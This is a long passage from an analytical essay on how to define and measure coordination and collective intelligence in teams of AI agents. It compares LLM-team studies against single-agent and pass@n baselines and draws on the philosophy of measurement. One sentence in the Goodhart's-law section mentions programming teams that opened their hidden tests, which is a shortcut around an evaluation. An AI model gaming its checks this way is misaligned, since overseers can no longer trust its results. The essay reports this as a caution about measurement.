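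Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, simulated groups of 2 to 16 simple agents that searched for good solutions to 30 mathematical tasks, and varied which agents could understand one another. Dense connections between agents raised performance by 1.60 standard deviations on tasks that required coordination, but lowered it by 0.55 on tasks that required negotiation. If groups differed only in their connections, the best at coordinating would tend to be the worst at negotiating, so a single factor would poorly summarize their performance across tasks.

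The agents' individual abilities had a different effect. Groups of eight scored about 0.9 or higher when each agent could search a wide range of options at every step, but only about 0.6 to 0.7 when each could search a narrow range. A researcher who mixed strong and weak searchers might well find a general factor that mainly reflected individual ability, as Bates and Gupta suspected of human groups. To find out whether AI teams have a *c* of their own, a researcher would have to give every team the same underlying model and vary only how its members work together.

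## Group intelligence as doing better than the members would apart

A common factor can't show whether one team was worth assembling. A more direct definition is that a group is intelligent if it does better than its members would apart. A tester can apply this to a single team on a single task, but the result depends on what "apart" means, because there are several ways to get an answer from agents that never communicate.

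Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 60% of the time on every question, and their errors are independent. There are at least three baselines for a team made up of these agents:

- One agent alone is right 60% of the time.
- A majority vote is right if at least three of the five are right, which happens with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or about 68%.
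- The pass@5, the probability that at least one of the five is right, is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%.

If the five agents discuss each question and their joint answer is right 75% of the time, the team beats both a single agent and the vote but falls far short of pass@5.

A team that falls short of pass@5 can still be useful. Without a way to check answers, such as a proof checker, a user with five conflicting answers doesn't know which one to trust, so 75% may be the best result available. Pass@n can also be high just because the agents' answers cover all the options. On yes-or-no questions, one agent that always answers yes and another that always answers no have a pass@2 of 100%, although both ignore the question.

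The baselines also depend on how errors are spread across questions. Suppose each agent is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. The average is still 60%, but a vote of five now gets 99% of the easy questions and 16% of the hard ones right, or 58% overall, which is worse than one agent. Pass@5 falls to 92%. Copies of one language model tend to find the same questions hard, so a tester should measure these baselines rather than calculate them from an average.

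### Collaboration gain

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a single number, the collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Here Φ_M is the team's performance, and Φ_S is the best a single agent can achieve with the same total resources. In the example, suppose one agent with five times its usual budget can reach 68% by answering five times and taking a vote among its answers. The team's gain is 0.75/0.68, or about 1.10. Comparing the team with one ordinary attempt would give 1.25. Fan and colleagues count a gain as real only if Γ exceeds 1 by a statistically significant margin. They call such a gain synergy, though not in the information-theoretic sense.

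The definition of Γ depends on the best way for one agent to use a budget, and nobody can be sure of having found it. If someone finds a better prompt for that agent, Γ will fall even though the team has not changed. A published Γ is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

A ratio can also mislead. A team that raises accuracy from 2% to 4% has a Γ of 2. One that raises it from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the errors but has a Γ of only 1.1. Fan and colleagues chose a ratio for simplicity and would accept other formulas.

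They also want to use Γ to decide which features of a team's design help. A feature qualifies if it improves performance and the resulting team has a Γ above 1. This test seems too crude, because whether a feature passes depends heavily on the rest of the team. A change that raised Γ from 0.80 to 0.95 would fail, while one that raised it from 1.20 to 1.21 would pass.

### One agent with the whole budget

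Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, made this kind of comparison directly by giving one agent the same number of "thinking" tokens (the pieces of text a model produces while reasoning) as a whole team. They used questions that required chaining several facts together. The five team designs they tested were a sequence of steps, parallel subtasks, parallel roles, a debate, and independent attempts with a judge.

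With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, and the best team design, debate, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, they found that the single agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

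There were apparent exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 500 tokens, the single agent scored 60% on one set of questions, while the debate and the sequence of steps each scored 66%. But budgets were least reliable with Gemini, so equal allowances did not guarantee equal use. A single call usually stopped showing its reasoning well before it reached its allowance, whereas a team made several calls and produced more reasoning in total.

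Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win. Let *C* be everything a single agent can read, *M* the messages that a team derives from it, and *Y* the correct answer. Processing *C* into messages cannot add information about the answer, so

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

An ideal reader of *C* would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*. But real models are not ideal readers, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team may do as well as a single agent when that agent loses track of a long or noisy text. The argument also ignores computation. A 200-digit number contains all the information needed to find its prime factors, but an agent that can't do the calculation still won't find them. And the inequality doesn't apply if the agents start with different facts and no single agent can read them all.

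### The equal-budget ladder

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, use all three baselines from the opening example and hold the cost fixed. They divide the tokens a group writes by the average number that one independent agent writes. If a group writes 60,000 tokens and one agent writes 10,000, they compare the group with six independent agents. They then grade the group on an "equal-budget ladder":

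1. The group beats one agent.
2. The group beats the majority vote of the independent agents that its tokens would pay for.
3. The group beats the pass@n of those agents.

A group must pass a statistical test at each level before it can try the next. A group that doesn't clearly beat a single agent stays at level 0.

A short proof shows why the top level matters. Suppose *n* agents answer independently and a rule picks one of their answers, such as a vote, a comparison of how confident the agents are, or a judge who reads all their reasoning. The chosen answer can be right only if at least one of the *n* answers is right. So on any question, the rule's chance of success is at most the chance that at least one agent is right, and the average of that second chance over all questions is pass@n. A group that exceeds pass@n must have done something other than choose among independent answers.

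A group that exceeds pass@n may not have done so because its members interacted. One agent that spends the whole budget on a single long attempt could also exceed pass@n, because it, like the group, isn't choosing among independent answers. To credit the interaction, a tester also needs to compare the group with Tran and Kiela's baseline.

He and colleagues also prove that pass@n is at most *n* times the accuracy of one agent. If one agent is right 5% of the time, pass@6 is at most 30%, so a good team has plenty of room to do better. If one agent is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, pass@4 is 99.99%, so a team has almost no room to do better. The ladder is therefore much easier to climb on tasks where individuals fail.

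### When every member has the same information

On tasks where every agent saw the whole question, He and colleagues found little benefit from discussion. Four agents running Qwen3.8-27B answered difficult science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. They scored 90.9% when they shared a message board and 89.9% when they debated, and neither score was clearly better than a single agent's. The pass@n was 94.8%.

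With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, He and colleagues compared three published team methods with an equal-budget vote on six benchmarks. None of the methods was clearly better than the vote on any benchmark, and some were much worse. On a benchmark of real software bugs, one method scored 51 percentage points below the vote and another scored 36 points below. He and colleagues had to adapt the methods to their own software and removed one method's final step of combining the answers, so the size of these gaps may not be typical, and the absence of any clear win is more informative.

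They did beat the vote on four benchmarks, by 4 to 13 points, when a reviewer chose among the members' answers. But the reviewer was the larger 27B model, which uses more computation per token. A 9B reviewer clearly beat the vote on only one of the four.

Teams did far better on DocSweep, a set of questions whose answers are scattered over many documents. Each agent could open any document but could take only 12 actions, too few to read everything relevant. A group that organised itself scored 20.0%, while a group in which three agents split the reading and a fourth combined their findings scored 93.0%, about 76 points above pass@n. This is good evidence that dividing the reading beats repeating it, but it does not show that a team beats one agent. He and colleagues kept only questions that a single reader could answer after opening every relevant document, so one agent with 48 actions might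 have done just as well.

### When the members hold different facts

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus found in 1985 that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and overlook facts that only one member has. In a hidden-profile task, which tests for this, the shared facts favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling their private facts.

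He and colleagues used 65 such tasks from a benchmark called HiddenBench, each with three options. Four Qwen3.8-27B agents each held part of the decisive facts. The pass@n in the table is for independent agents that together cost as much as the group, each with one member's share of the facts.

| What the members exchanged | Accuracy | Pass@n | Highest baseline beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 36.9% | 70.0% | Majority vote |
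| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 70.3% | Majority vote |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that facts were split | 84.1% | 73.2% | Pass@n |
| All facts, with free comments | 88.1% | 69.1% | Pass@n |
| Facts only | 95.9% | 64.9% | Pass@n |

The groups that passed on facts did much better than the groups that mainly passed on opinions. A member who has seen only some of the facts may reach the wrong conclusion, and the others may adopt it instead of asking for the evidence. Comments attached to the facts also did some harm, because their arguments could mislead even an agent that had read every fact.

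He and colleagues acknowledge that beating the vote means little here, because independent agents with partial facts mostly vote for the wrong option. The same concern applies to pass@n, since those agents also have only some of the facts. A single agent with all the facts and an equal budget scored 94.2%, almost the same as the best group in the table. The group therefore overcame the split in the facts but did not reason much better than one well-informed agent. Overcoming the split is valuable if nobody can put the facts in one place, but otherwise it is simpler to give them all to one agent.

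Organising a group also uses tokens. In another experiment, each agent could read only one message but could give its reading allowance to a teammate. In about a third of runs, the agents made one member a hub that read everything, without being told to. Allowing these transfers raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%. But the group used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, whose pass@n was about 80%. When the researchers chose the hub, the group scored 86.3% with about half as many tokens. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3.8-27B formed hubs often.

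A group can also improve when its members do no better alone. He et al. trained a 9B model on messages that its own group had written and that had passed an automatic check. After one round, an agent given every fact scored 92.6%, compared with 92.7% before. On the tasks that agents could solve alone both before and after training, the group's accuracy when the facts were split among its agents rose by 17.7 points. This is one of the clearest cases of an ability that belongs to the group, because the agents had apparently learned to share facts better rather than to reason better.

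### Which tasks suit teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks where agents use tools over several steps. In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work and checks it. In a decentralised team, agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents. The study tested 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

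The table shows five of the benchmarks. The changes are relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
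| Software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

On the sixth benchmark, which involved command-line work, independent teams gained 1.7% and centralised teams lost 19.2%. The average change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

Records of individual runs suggest that the results differ so much because some tasks divide naturally among agents and others don't. For a financial question, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess its operations. To make an object in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. A team split the lookup, an inventory check and the crafting among three agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

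Kim and colleagues also computed several measures from these records. Overhead is the percentage of extra reasoning turns compared with a single agent. Message density is the number of messages per turn, and redundancy is how similar the agents' outputs are. Efficiency is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns. Error amplification estimates how much extra work is caused by coordination failures.

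| Measure | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Message density | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

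Independent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the last row does not mean that independent teams got 17 times as many tasks wrong. Kim and colleagues also used just one value per measure for each architecture across all benchmarks, so their statistical model has little power to separate the effect of, say, redundancy from everything else that differs between the five architectures.

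The budgets were probably not equal. Kim and colleagues say in one passage that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, and in another that they matched the maximum number of iterations. Yet single agents achieved about three times as much success per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams (67.7 against 21.5) with almost the same success rate, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The 80.8% gain in financial analysis may therefore be partly due to extra computation. The finding that teams did worse in Minecraft is more reliable, because extra tokens should have helped them.

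The best-supported finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Most of the table fits this pattern, but decentralised teams gained slightly on office work, where the single agent already scored 62.9%. If the threshold holds for newer models, which succeed alone more often, teams will help on fewer of these tasks.

### Populations that give no joint answer

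All these comparisons require the group to give a single answer. The *Superminds Test* tried to apply the idea to MoltBook, a social network where over two million AI agents post and comment as they choose. It counts the population as collectively intelligent if the group's result is better than the best individual's.

A tester could pick the "best individual" separately for each question, but the baseline would then be pass@n with *n* in the millions, and some agent would probably be right by luck. The *Superminds Test* instead uses an easier baseline, the average performance of strong models answering alone. It posted 2,158 very hard exam questions, checked whether any single comment was right, and had a language model judge whether the thread as a whole reached the right answer.

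At least one comment was right on 0.19% of the questions, and the thread as a whole was right on 0.14%. GPT-5.2 alone scored 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.7%. But 98.4% of the posts got no comments. On the 35 questions that got comments, the threads reached three right answers and the two models got five and seven. These numbers are too small to conclude much.

The group failed easier tasks for the same reason. In 103 posts, the researchers spread the facts for a school-level sum over several comments, and 93 got no reply from other agents. Of the 12 replies that attempted an answer, 11 were correct. In another 50 posts, an agent only had to continue a count, but 35 got no reply.

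The *Superminds Test* concludes that collective intelligence does not emerge from scale alone. The evidence supports this, but it is more informative about whether the agents take part than about what they could do together. No one had given the agents a reason to answer a stranger's exam question. A post without replies also uses almost none of the population's computation, so the test is very far from an equal-budget comparison.

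### What to hold equal

Budgets can be measured in tokens or in other units, and papers differ in which tokens they count. Tran and Kiela count the tokens an agent uses to think. He and colleagues count everything an agent writes but not what it reads. This favours groups, because an agent writes a message once but several others may have to read it. Fan and colleagues would choose the unit according to what limits the task, such as tokens or tool calls.

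As with the ten people who practised together, the choice of unit can change whether a group counts as doing better, because a team that works in parallel may use more computation than one agent and still finish much sooner. But some results do not depend on the unit. In He and colleagues' shared-information tests with the 9B model, no group beat pass@n, whether the researchers counted tokens written, all tokens, agents or calls.

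People also have reasons to want a team that none of these baselines reflects. Two hospitals that may not pool their patients' records can't use one fully informed agent, however well it would do. A second delivery robot is useful when the first breaks down, but a test in which nothing breaks doesn't measure this benefit. For robots, the meaning of "apart" isn't clear either. Suppose one robot makes 50 deliveries a day and a pair sharing a building makes 90. The pair does worse than two robots in separate buildings, which would make 100, but the owner may have only one building and 90 parcels.

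A defender of equal budgets can reply that speed, privacy and reliability are reasons to buy a team, not signs that it is intelligent. This seems right, but it implies that a buyer shouldn't treat collaboration gain as a measure of a team's value.

A large gain also doesn't mean that a group performs well. The self-organised group on DocSweep answered only 20.0% of questions and still beat the vote, while the groups that got about 90% on GPQA-Diamond stayed at the bottom of the ladder. The ladder is meant to measure what interaction adds, so this is not a flaw. But it means developers can easily make a team look impressive by comparing it with agents that have too few facts or actions to do the job alone.

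## Why the definitions do not converge

Two testers may disagree about whether a team is intelligent only because one compared it with a single agent and the other with pass@n. Stating their baselines resolves the disagreement. Other disputes about coordination and intelligence would remain after that kind of clarification, because "ill-defined" can mean at least four different things.

### Four faults

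A word is ambiguous if it has several senses. "Bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, and nobody asks which is really a bank. A word is vague, like "bald", if it has no sharp boundary. A word is relative if its use depends on something speakers often leave out. For example, the same person can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. A word is contested if people agree on the facts but apply it differently because they value different things, as two critics may do with "art".

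| Fault | "Coordinated" | "Intelligent", of a group |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Severe: managed dependencies, matched choices, shared intentions and statistical dependence are different things | Considerable: a common factor across tasks differs from a gain over working apart |
| Vagueness | Mild: nobody has said how few collisions are few enough | Mild: most measures give a degree |
| Relativity | Considerable: the verdict may depend on a goal and on how the analyst divides up the work | Severe: the score depends on the tasks, the group's boundary and the budget |
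| Contestedness | Slight | Moderate: people disagree about which abilities deserve the name |

Vagueness is the easiest of these to tolerate. Measurement specialists already allow for it, and they call the error that comes from a loosely defined quantity "definitional uncertainty" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Measurement in Science*). Suppose a tester counts near misses at the robots' door and finds 12 a month within 50 centimetres but 5 within 30. The tester can report both numbers, and a reader who prefers another distance will at least know roughly what to expect.

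The other faults are harder to remove. There are five reasons to think that no single definition or score will suit everyone, however carefully it is designed.

### Same behaviour, different mechanisms

The delivery robots illustrate one of them:

1. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.
2. Some people call a group coordinated because of how it behaves, and others because of the mechanism behind its behaviour.
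3. A definition based on behaviour has to treat groups that behave identically alike, while one based on mechanism may not.
4. So no single definition can match everyone's use of the word.

Intervening is the best way to distinguish mechanisms that look identical in a month of video, because they rarely react the same way when someone cuts the radio or blocks a robot. Cronbach and Meehl thought that retesting people after an experimental intervention was more informative than just retesting them later. They cite the psychologist Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. He argued that the maze test was therefore the better measure of planning.

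Denny Borsboom, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a test is a valid measure of an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. By this standard, counting collisions in light traffic is not a valid test of whether robots can negotiate, because the count would be zero whether or not they can.

Intervening on a group can reveal its mechanism, but it can't show which mechanisms should count as coordination. Two testers may establish beyond doubt that a group of robots follows a fixed rule and still disagree about whether the robots are coordinated. Their disagreement is then about what the word means, and using a separate term for each meaning would end it.

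### Boundaries and tasks

Another argument applies mainly to intelligence:

1. A group's score depends on which people, programs and instruments the tester counts as part of it.
2. Nothing in the group itself determines what to count.
3. So a group has no score of its own, only a score relative to a boundary.

A defender of group intelligence can reply that testers should choose the boundary that predicts best. Suppose a central scheduler directs the delivery robots. If the owner wants to know what will happen when the network fails, a model that includes the scheduler will predict better. If the owner plans to move the robots to a building with a different scheduler, a model of the robots alone may be more useful. The defender accepts that the best boundary depends on the owner's question, but this is much less worrying because the choice is not arbitrary once the question is fixed.

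Rankings depend on the tasks in a similar way:

1. One team can beat another at some tasks and lose to it at others.
2. To rank them overall, a tester has to decide how much each task counts.
3. No set of weights is right for every purpose.
4. So there is no single correct ranking of teams by intelligence.

Suppose team A scores 90 at sorting and 50 at negotiating, while team B scores 60 and 70. A ranks first if negotiating counts for less than 60% of the total, and B ranks first if it counts for more. A tester can publish that threshold and let buyers apply their own weights. If A had scored higher on both tasks, the weights wouldn't affect the ranking.

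The weights would also matter little if results on different tasks were closely correlated, which is one reason to look for a common factor. In the largest dataset on human groups, however, the average correlation between tasks was 0.27, low enough that the choice of tasks still matters. If scores follow a bell curve, two groups chosen at random will rank the same way on two tasks with that correlation about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated tasks.

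The choice of tasks can even change what "intelligence" means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from seven parts, including vocabulary, arithmetic and reaction time. Four parts correlate, and the psychologist concludes that the factor they share, intelligence, is skill with words. Then a wooden-block puzzle, which the examiner explains entirely in mime, turns out to share that factor, so the psychologist has to revise the idea of intelligence again. Researchers who add new tasks to a test of groups can expect to make similar revisions.

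### Coordinated, or coordinated well

"Coordinated" is often a compliment, and this leads to a fourth argument:

1. People often call a group coordinated only if its members fit together well.
2. Whether they fit together well depends on a goal.
3. People can have different goals for the same group.
4. So they can agree on every fact about the group and still disagree about whether it is coordinated.

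Suppose two hospital robots take strict turns at a door. The building manager, who wants short queues, calls them well coordinated. A nurse disagrees, having just watched a robot carrying clean sheets go ahead of one carrying blood for a transfusion.

The natural reply is to ask first whether the robots fit their actions together, and then separately how well the result serves a stated goal. Ordinary usage supports this separation, since drivers who resent high petrol prices can say that the stations coordinated without meaning it as praise. But the two questions may not separate completely, because "managing" a dependency seems to imply that some outcomes are better than others. Perhaps a minimal goal that everybody shares, such as not jamming the door, is enough to answer the first question.

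### Measures that become targets

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but "Goodhart's law" now usually refers to a more general argument:

1. A proxy tracks a construct only under certain conditions, including how people or agents currently behave.
2. If a reward depends on the proxy, they will look for cheap ways to raise it.
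3. Some of the cheapest ways leave the construct unchanged.
4. So a measure that people use as a target stops tracking the construct.

If a regulator rewarded mutual information between two robots' actions, a developer could get the maximum score by connecting both robots to one timer, even if neither robot ever responded to the other. The programming teams that opened their hidden tests took a similar shortcut.

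The conclusion is too strong, because not every way of raising a score is cheating. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the psychologist Gulliksen's distinction between two effects of coaching pupils for a mental test. If the coaching also improves how pupils think in school, the test remains valid. If it improves only their test-taking, the test was a poor measure of what it was meant to measure. Pressure on a proxy can therefore reveal that it was already a poor measure.

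Goodhart's law may help explain why the definitions keep changing. Designers replace a benchmark when teams learn to exploit it, and the replacement usually measures something slightly different. This doesn't show that the definitions are bad, since Goodhart's law would apply even to a perfectly defined construct. Temperature remains a usable measure even when it is a target, because an inspector who suspects a false reading can check it with another thermometer, whereas coordination has no second instrument that everyone trusts.

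### Bridgman's operations and Cronbach and Meehl's network

Philosophers of science have met most of these problems before. Percy Bridgman's operationalism defines a concept by the procedure for measuring it. It grew out of his laboratory work, where he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before and every existing gauge broke down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had to keep inventing new gauges, and he worried about using an old word for what they measured. Even "length" seemed to him to cover several concepts, because astronomers don't measure the distance to a star with a metre stick.

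Under Bridgman's strict rule, each way of measuring something defines a separate concept. Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that this would multiply concepts without end, and that science would lose the general laws that make its concepts worth having. The 19 or more approaches to information decomposition would give at least 19 concepts of synergy, and each way of counting tokens would give another concept of collaboration gain.

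Bridgman allowed several procedures to share a name if their results agreed wherever more than one applied. Some measures of coordination fail even this lenient test. In the game scenarios that Tessera and colleagues studied, action coupling and influence over time both count as coordination, but they often appeared in different places. Bridgman's rule is also a reason for caution about stretching a concept to new cases. Woolley and colleagues defined collective intelligence for groups of two to five people in a room, and it is not obvious that the same property exists in a network of two million AI agents.

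Cronbach and Meehl define a construct by a network of predictions instead of by one procedure. To explain what anxiety is, a psychologist states the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable signs, such as sweating palms. Two very different tests measure the same thing if the network links both to the same construct.

A construct of this kind can be useful without a neat definition. One scale in a well-known personality questionnaire was developed to identify patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Researchers later found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, students whose classmates thought them irresponsible, and professional actors. Cronbach and Meehl invite the reader to write a short description of behaviour that covers both "trigger-happy hunters and Broadway actors", yet clinicians who knew the scale could predict these results.

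Researchers also have to share such a network. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test of aggressiveness works and the other that it doesn't. Likewise, a coordination test that gives the highest score to robots following a fixed rule would satisfy researchers who use Malone and Crowston's definition but not those who use Bratman's.

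This is probably the best account of what a good definition of coordination would need, but few links in the network are well supported. Researchers can predict that blocking one robot will change what a responsive partner does, but in a more complex case, the link between congruence and software quality held in two companies and failed in 25 open-source projects. Psychologists have not done much better. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

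### Carnap's replacements

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap would replace "coordinated" with a more exact concept rather than look for its true meaning. He called this method explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he wanted the replacement to be exact, similar enough to the old concept for its intended uses, fruitful in science and, if possible, simple. The replacement may depart from ordinary usage. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the new classification was more useful, and an engineer could define "coordinated" to exclude robots on timers for the same reason.

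Carnap thought that concepts often develop from a simple label ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") and then to a number (25 degrees). One word may also need several replacements. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, and Carnap split this into two ideas:

- Absolute confirmation: the probability of the hypothesis, given the evidence, is above a chosen threshold.
- Incremental confirmation: the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis.

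A symptom that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely, if the threshold for absolute confirmation is 50%. Carnap conflated the two senses in parts of his 1950 book. "Collectively intelligent" seems to need the same distinction. One team may raise the success rate from 5% to 20%, while another succeeds 90% of the time but does no better than one of its members alone. Calling either team intelligent without saying in which sense can lead to a pointless argument.

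Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language, so a clearer question is an improvement. His reply works well for "confirmation" but less well where the old word has legal or commercial force. If a contract promises "coordinated" robots and the supplier tests only for collisions, the customer can fairly complain that the supplier changed the subject.

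Brun (2015) distinguishes explication, which re-engineers a concept for theoretical purposes, from making a term more exact for purely practical reasons. A rule that robots must stay 50 centimetres apart is exact and may be useful to an inspector, even if it contributes nothing to a theory of coordination.

A more drastic option is to replace the words with narrower ones. A tester would report how often two robots collide under random delays and how each responds when the other is blocked, instead of calling the pair coordinated. Dhar and colleagues propose this kind of change when they replace "intelligence" with "generality". Narrower terms remove most of the ambiguity, but they are still relative, since a "gain over one agent" depends on the budget and the set of tasks. Dropping the general words also makes it harder for ideas to move between fields, because the fields lose a shared vocabulary.

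### Family resemblance and contested concepts

In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Many have winners, but a child who throws a ball against a wall isn't trying to win. Some need skill and others only luck. He concluded that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family.

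"Coordinated" seems to work the same way. The players in a string quartet listen to one another and share a goal, drivers who keep right share a rule, and ants respond to one another's scent. No single feature makes all three groups coordinated, which would explain why each definition so far has met a convincing counterexample. But this idea is little help in testing a new case, because it leaves open which similarities matter and how many are enough. For example, strangers asleep in different cities resemble dancers holding a pose, because both groups are still at the same time, yet only the dancers seem coordinated.

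Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, suggested that some disputes over words are reasonable even though argument can't settle them. He imagined a championship with no scores or judges. Every team plays a game something like skittles, but one relies on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters say their team plays best and try to win over everyone else.

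Gallie gives five conditions for an essentially contested concept. People use the concept to praise an achievement, the achievement has several parts, people can reasonably rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as the achievement. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie then considers the objection that the sides may just be confused, because they are using one word for different concepts. To rule this out, he adds two conditions. All sides must trace their use of the word to an original example whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their competition helps to develop what that example achieved.

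The objection mostly succeeds for coordination, which does not fit Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept well. Lewis described how drivers come to keep to one side of the road, and Bratman described how two people paint a house together. Their accounts share no exemplar, and both can be correct. Intelligence fits the conditions better. Calling something intelligent praises it, the word covers many abilities, and people revise what it requires as machines improve. Human intelligence often serves as the shared exemplar, as it does for Chollet.

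If group intelligence is contested in Gallie's sense, more data will not settle its definition. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, compares Gallie's championship example to an accreditation body trying to define "competence", where people use evidence to argue their positions but rarely converge. The body still has to issue certificates, so it has to choose a standard and give its reasons.

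### How temperature became measurable

Temperature is the most encouraging precedent. It also began with a rough idea and instruments that disagreed. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo uses Hasok Chang's history to describe how scientists improved the idea and the instruments together.

Thermometer makers needed fixed points, but water did not always boil at the same temperature. When the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, the boiling points marked on the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. After Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, the water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. The solution was to control the conditions. Henry Cavendish advised exposing the thermometer only to the steam, in a closed vessel, according to NYU's lecture notes on Chang.

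Scientists also used imperfect measurements to get better ones, which Chang calls epistemic iteration. In NYU's example, Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The mixing vessel affects the result unless it starts at the temperature of the mixture, which is what the experimenter is trying to find out. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids. Suppose the halfway point is 50 degrees, the right answer is 40, and the vessel contributes a tenth of the result. The first reading is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 = 41. If the experimenter then starts the vessel at 41, the next reading is 40.1, and the one after that is 40.01, so the readings approach the right answer even though the starting assumption was wrong.

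Independent methods could then support one another. In 1837, Claude Pouillet used a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically, to find that mercury freezes at −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that, according to NYU.

Progress was less smooth at high temperatures. Mercury boils away in a kiln, so the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, one furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Daniell could tell that something was wrong without an agreed standard, because he knew that silver melts soon after it turns bright red, without much more fuel, and Wedgwood's numbers put those two temperatures enormously far apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rough knowledge of what fire does to objects gave "temperature" a meaning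 where no agreed instrument worked.

### Could coordination follow the same path?

Coordination and group intelligence meet some of these conditions. People agree on many clear cases, as they did about hot and cold. Researchers can also create some fixed points. Agents that never interacted should score zero for influence on each other, and a robot programmed to copy another should score high. For a team of language models, the natural reference point is one agent with the same budget. That reference point changes whenever a developer releases a better model, but testers could keep one version as a standard.

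Controlling the conditions may make measurements more repeatable. When Destefanis and Aste ran the same teams twice, message counts agreed much more closely between runs on the task that gave agents little choice about whom to talk to. A regulator who wants repeatable results might begin with tightly constrained tasks, although these may reveal less about how agents behave when they organise themselves.

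The field mainly lacks agreement between independent methods. Thermometers based on air, alcohol and electricity gave almost the same freezing point for mercury, whereas different measures of coordination often give conflicting results about whether any coordination is present.

There may also be no single quantity to find. Scientists can compare the temperatures of almost any two objects because objects that touch approach the same temperature, but nothing similar happens when two teams meet. Joel Michell similarly complains that psychologists assume attributes such as intelligence are quantities without seriously testing whether they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that some statistical models do test this indirectly, because the models could fail to fit people's answers. Researchers have hardly begun to run such tests for groups.

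Scientists also had to separate temperature from quantity of heat, and the study of heat advanced once Joseph Black and others did so. A cup of boiling water and a full kettle of it are equally hot, but the kettle holds more heat. Coordination probably needs a similar split. The kind of improvement Chang describes is plausible for measures of how much one agent changes its behaviour when a tester changes another's, and of how much a team outperforms one agent with the same budget. A single number for "coordination" is much less likely to emerge.

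### Is any scientific term better defined?

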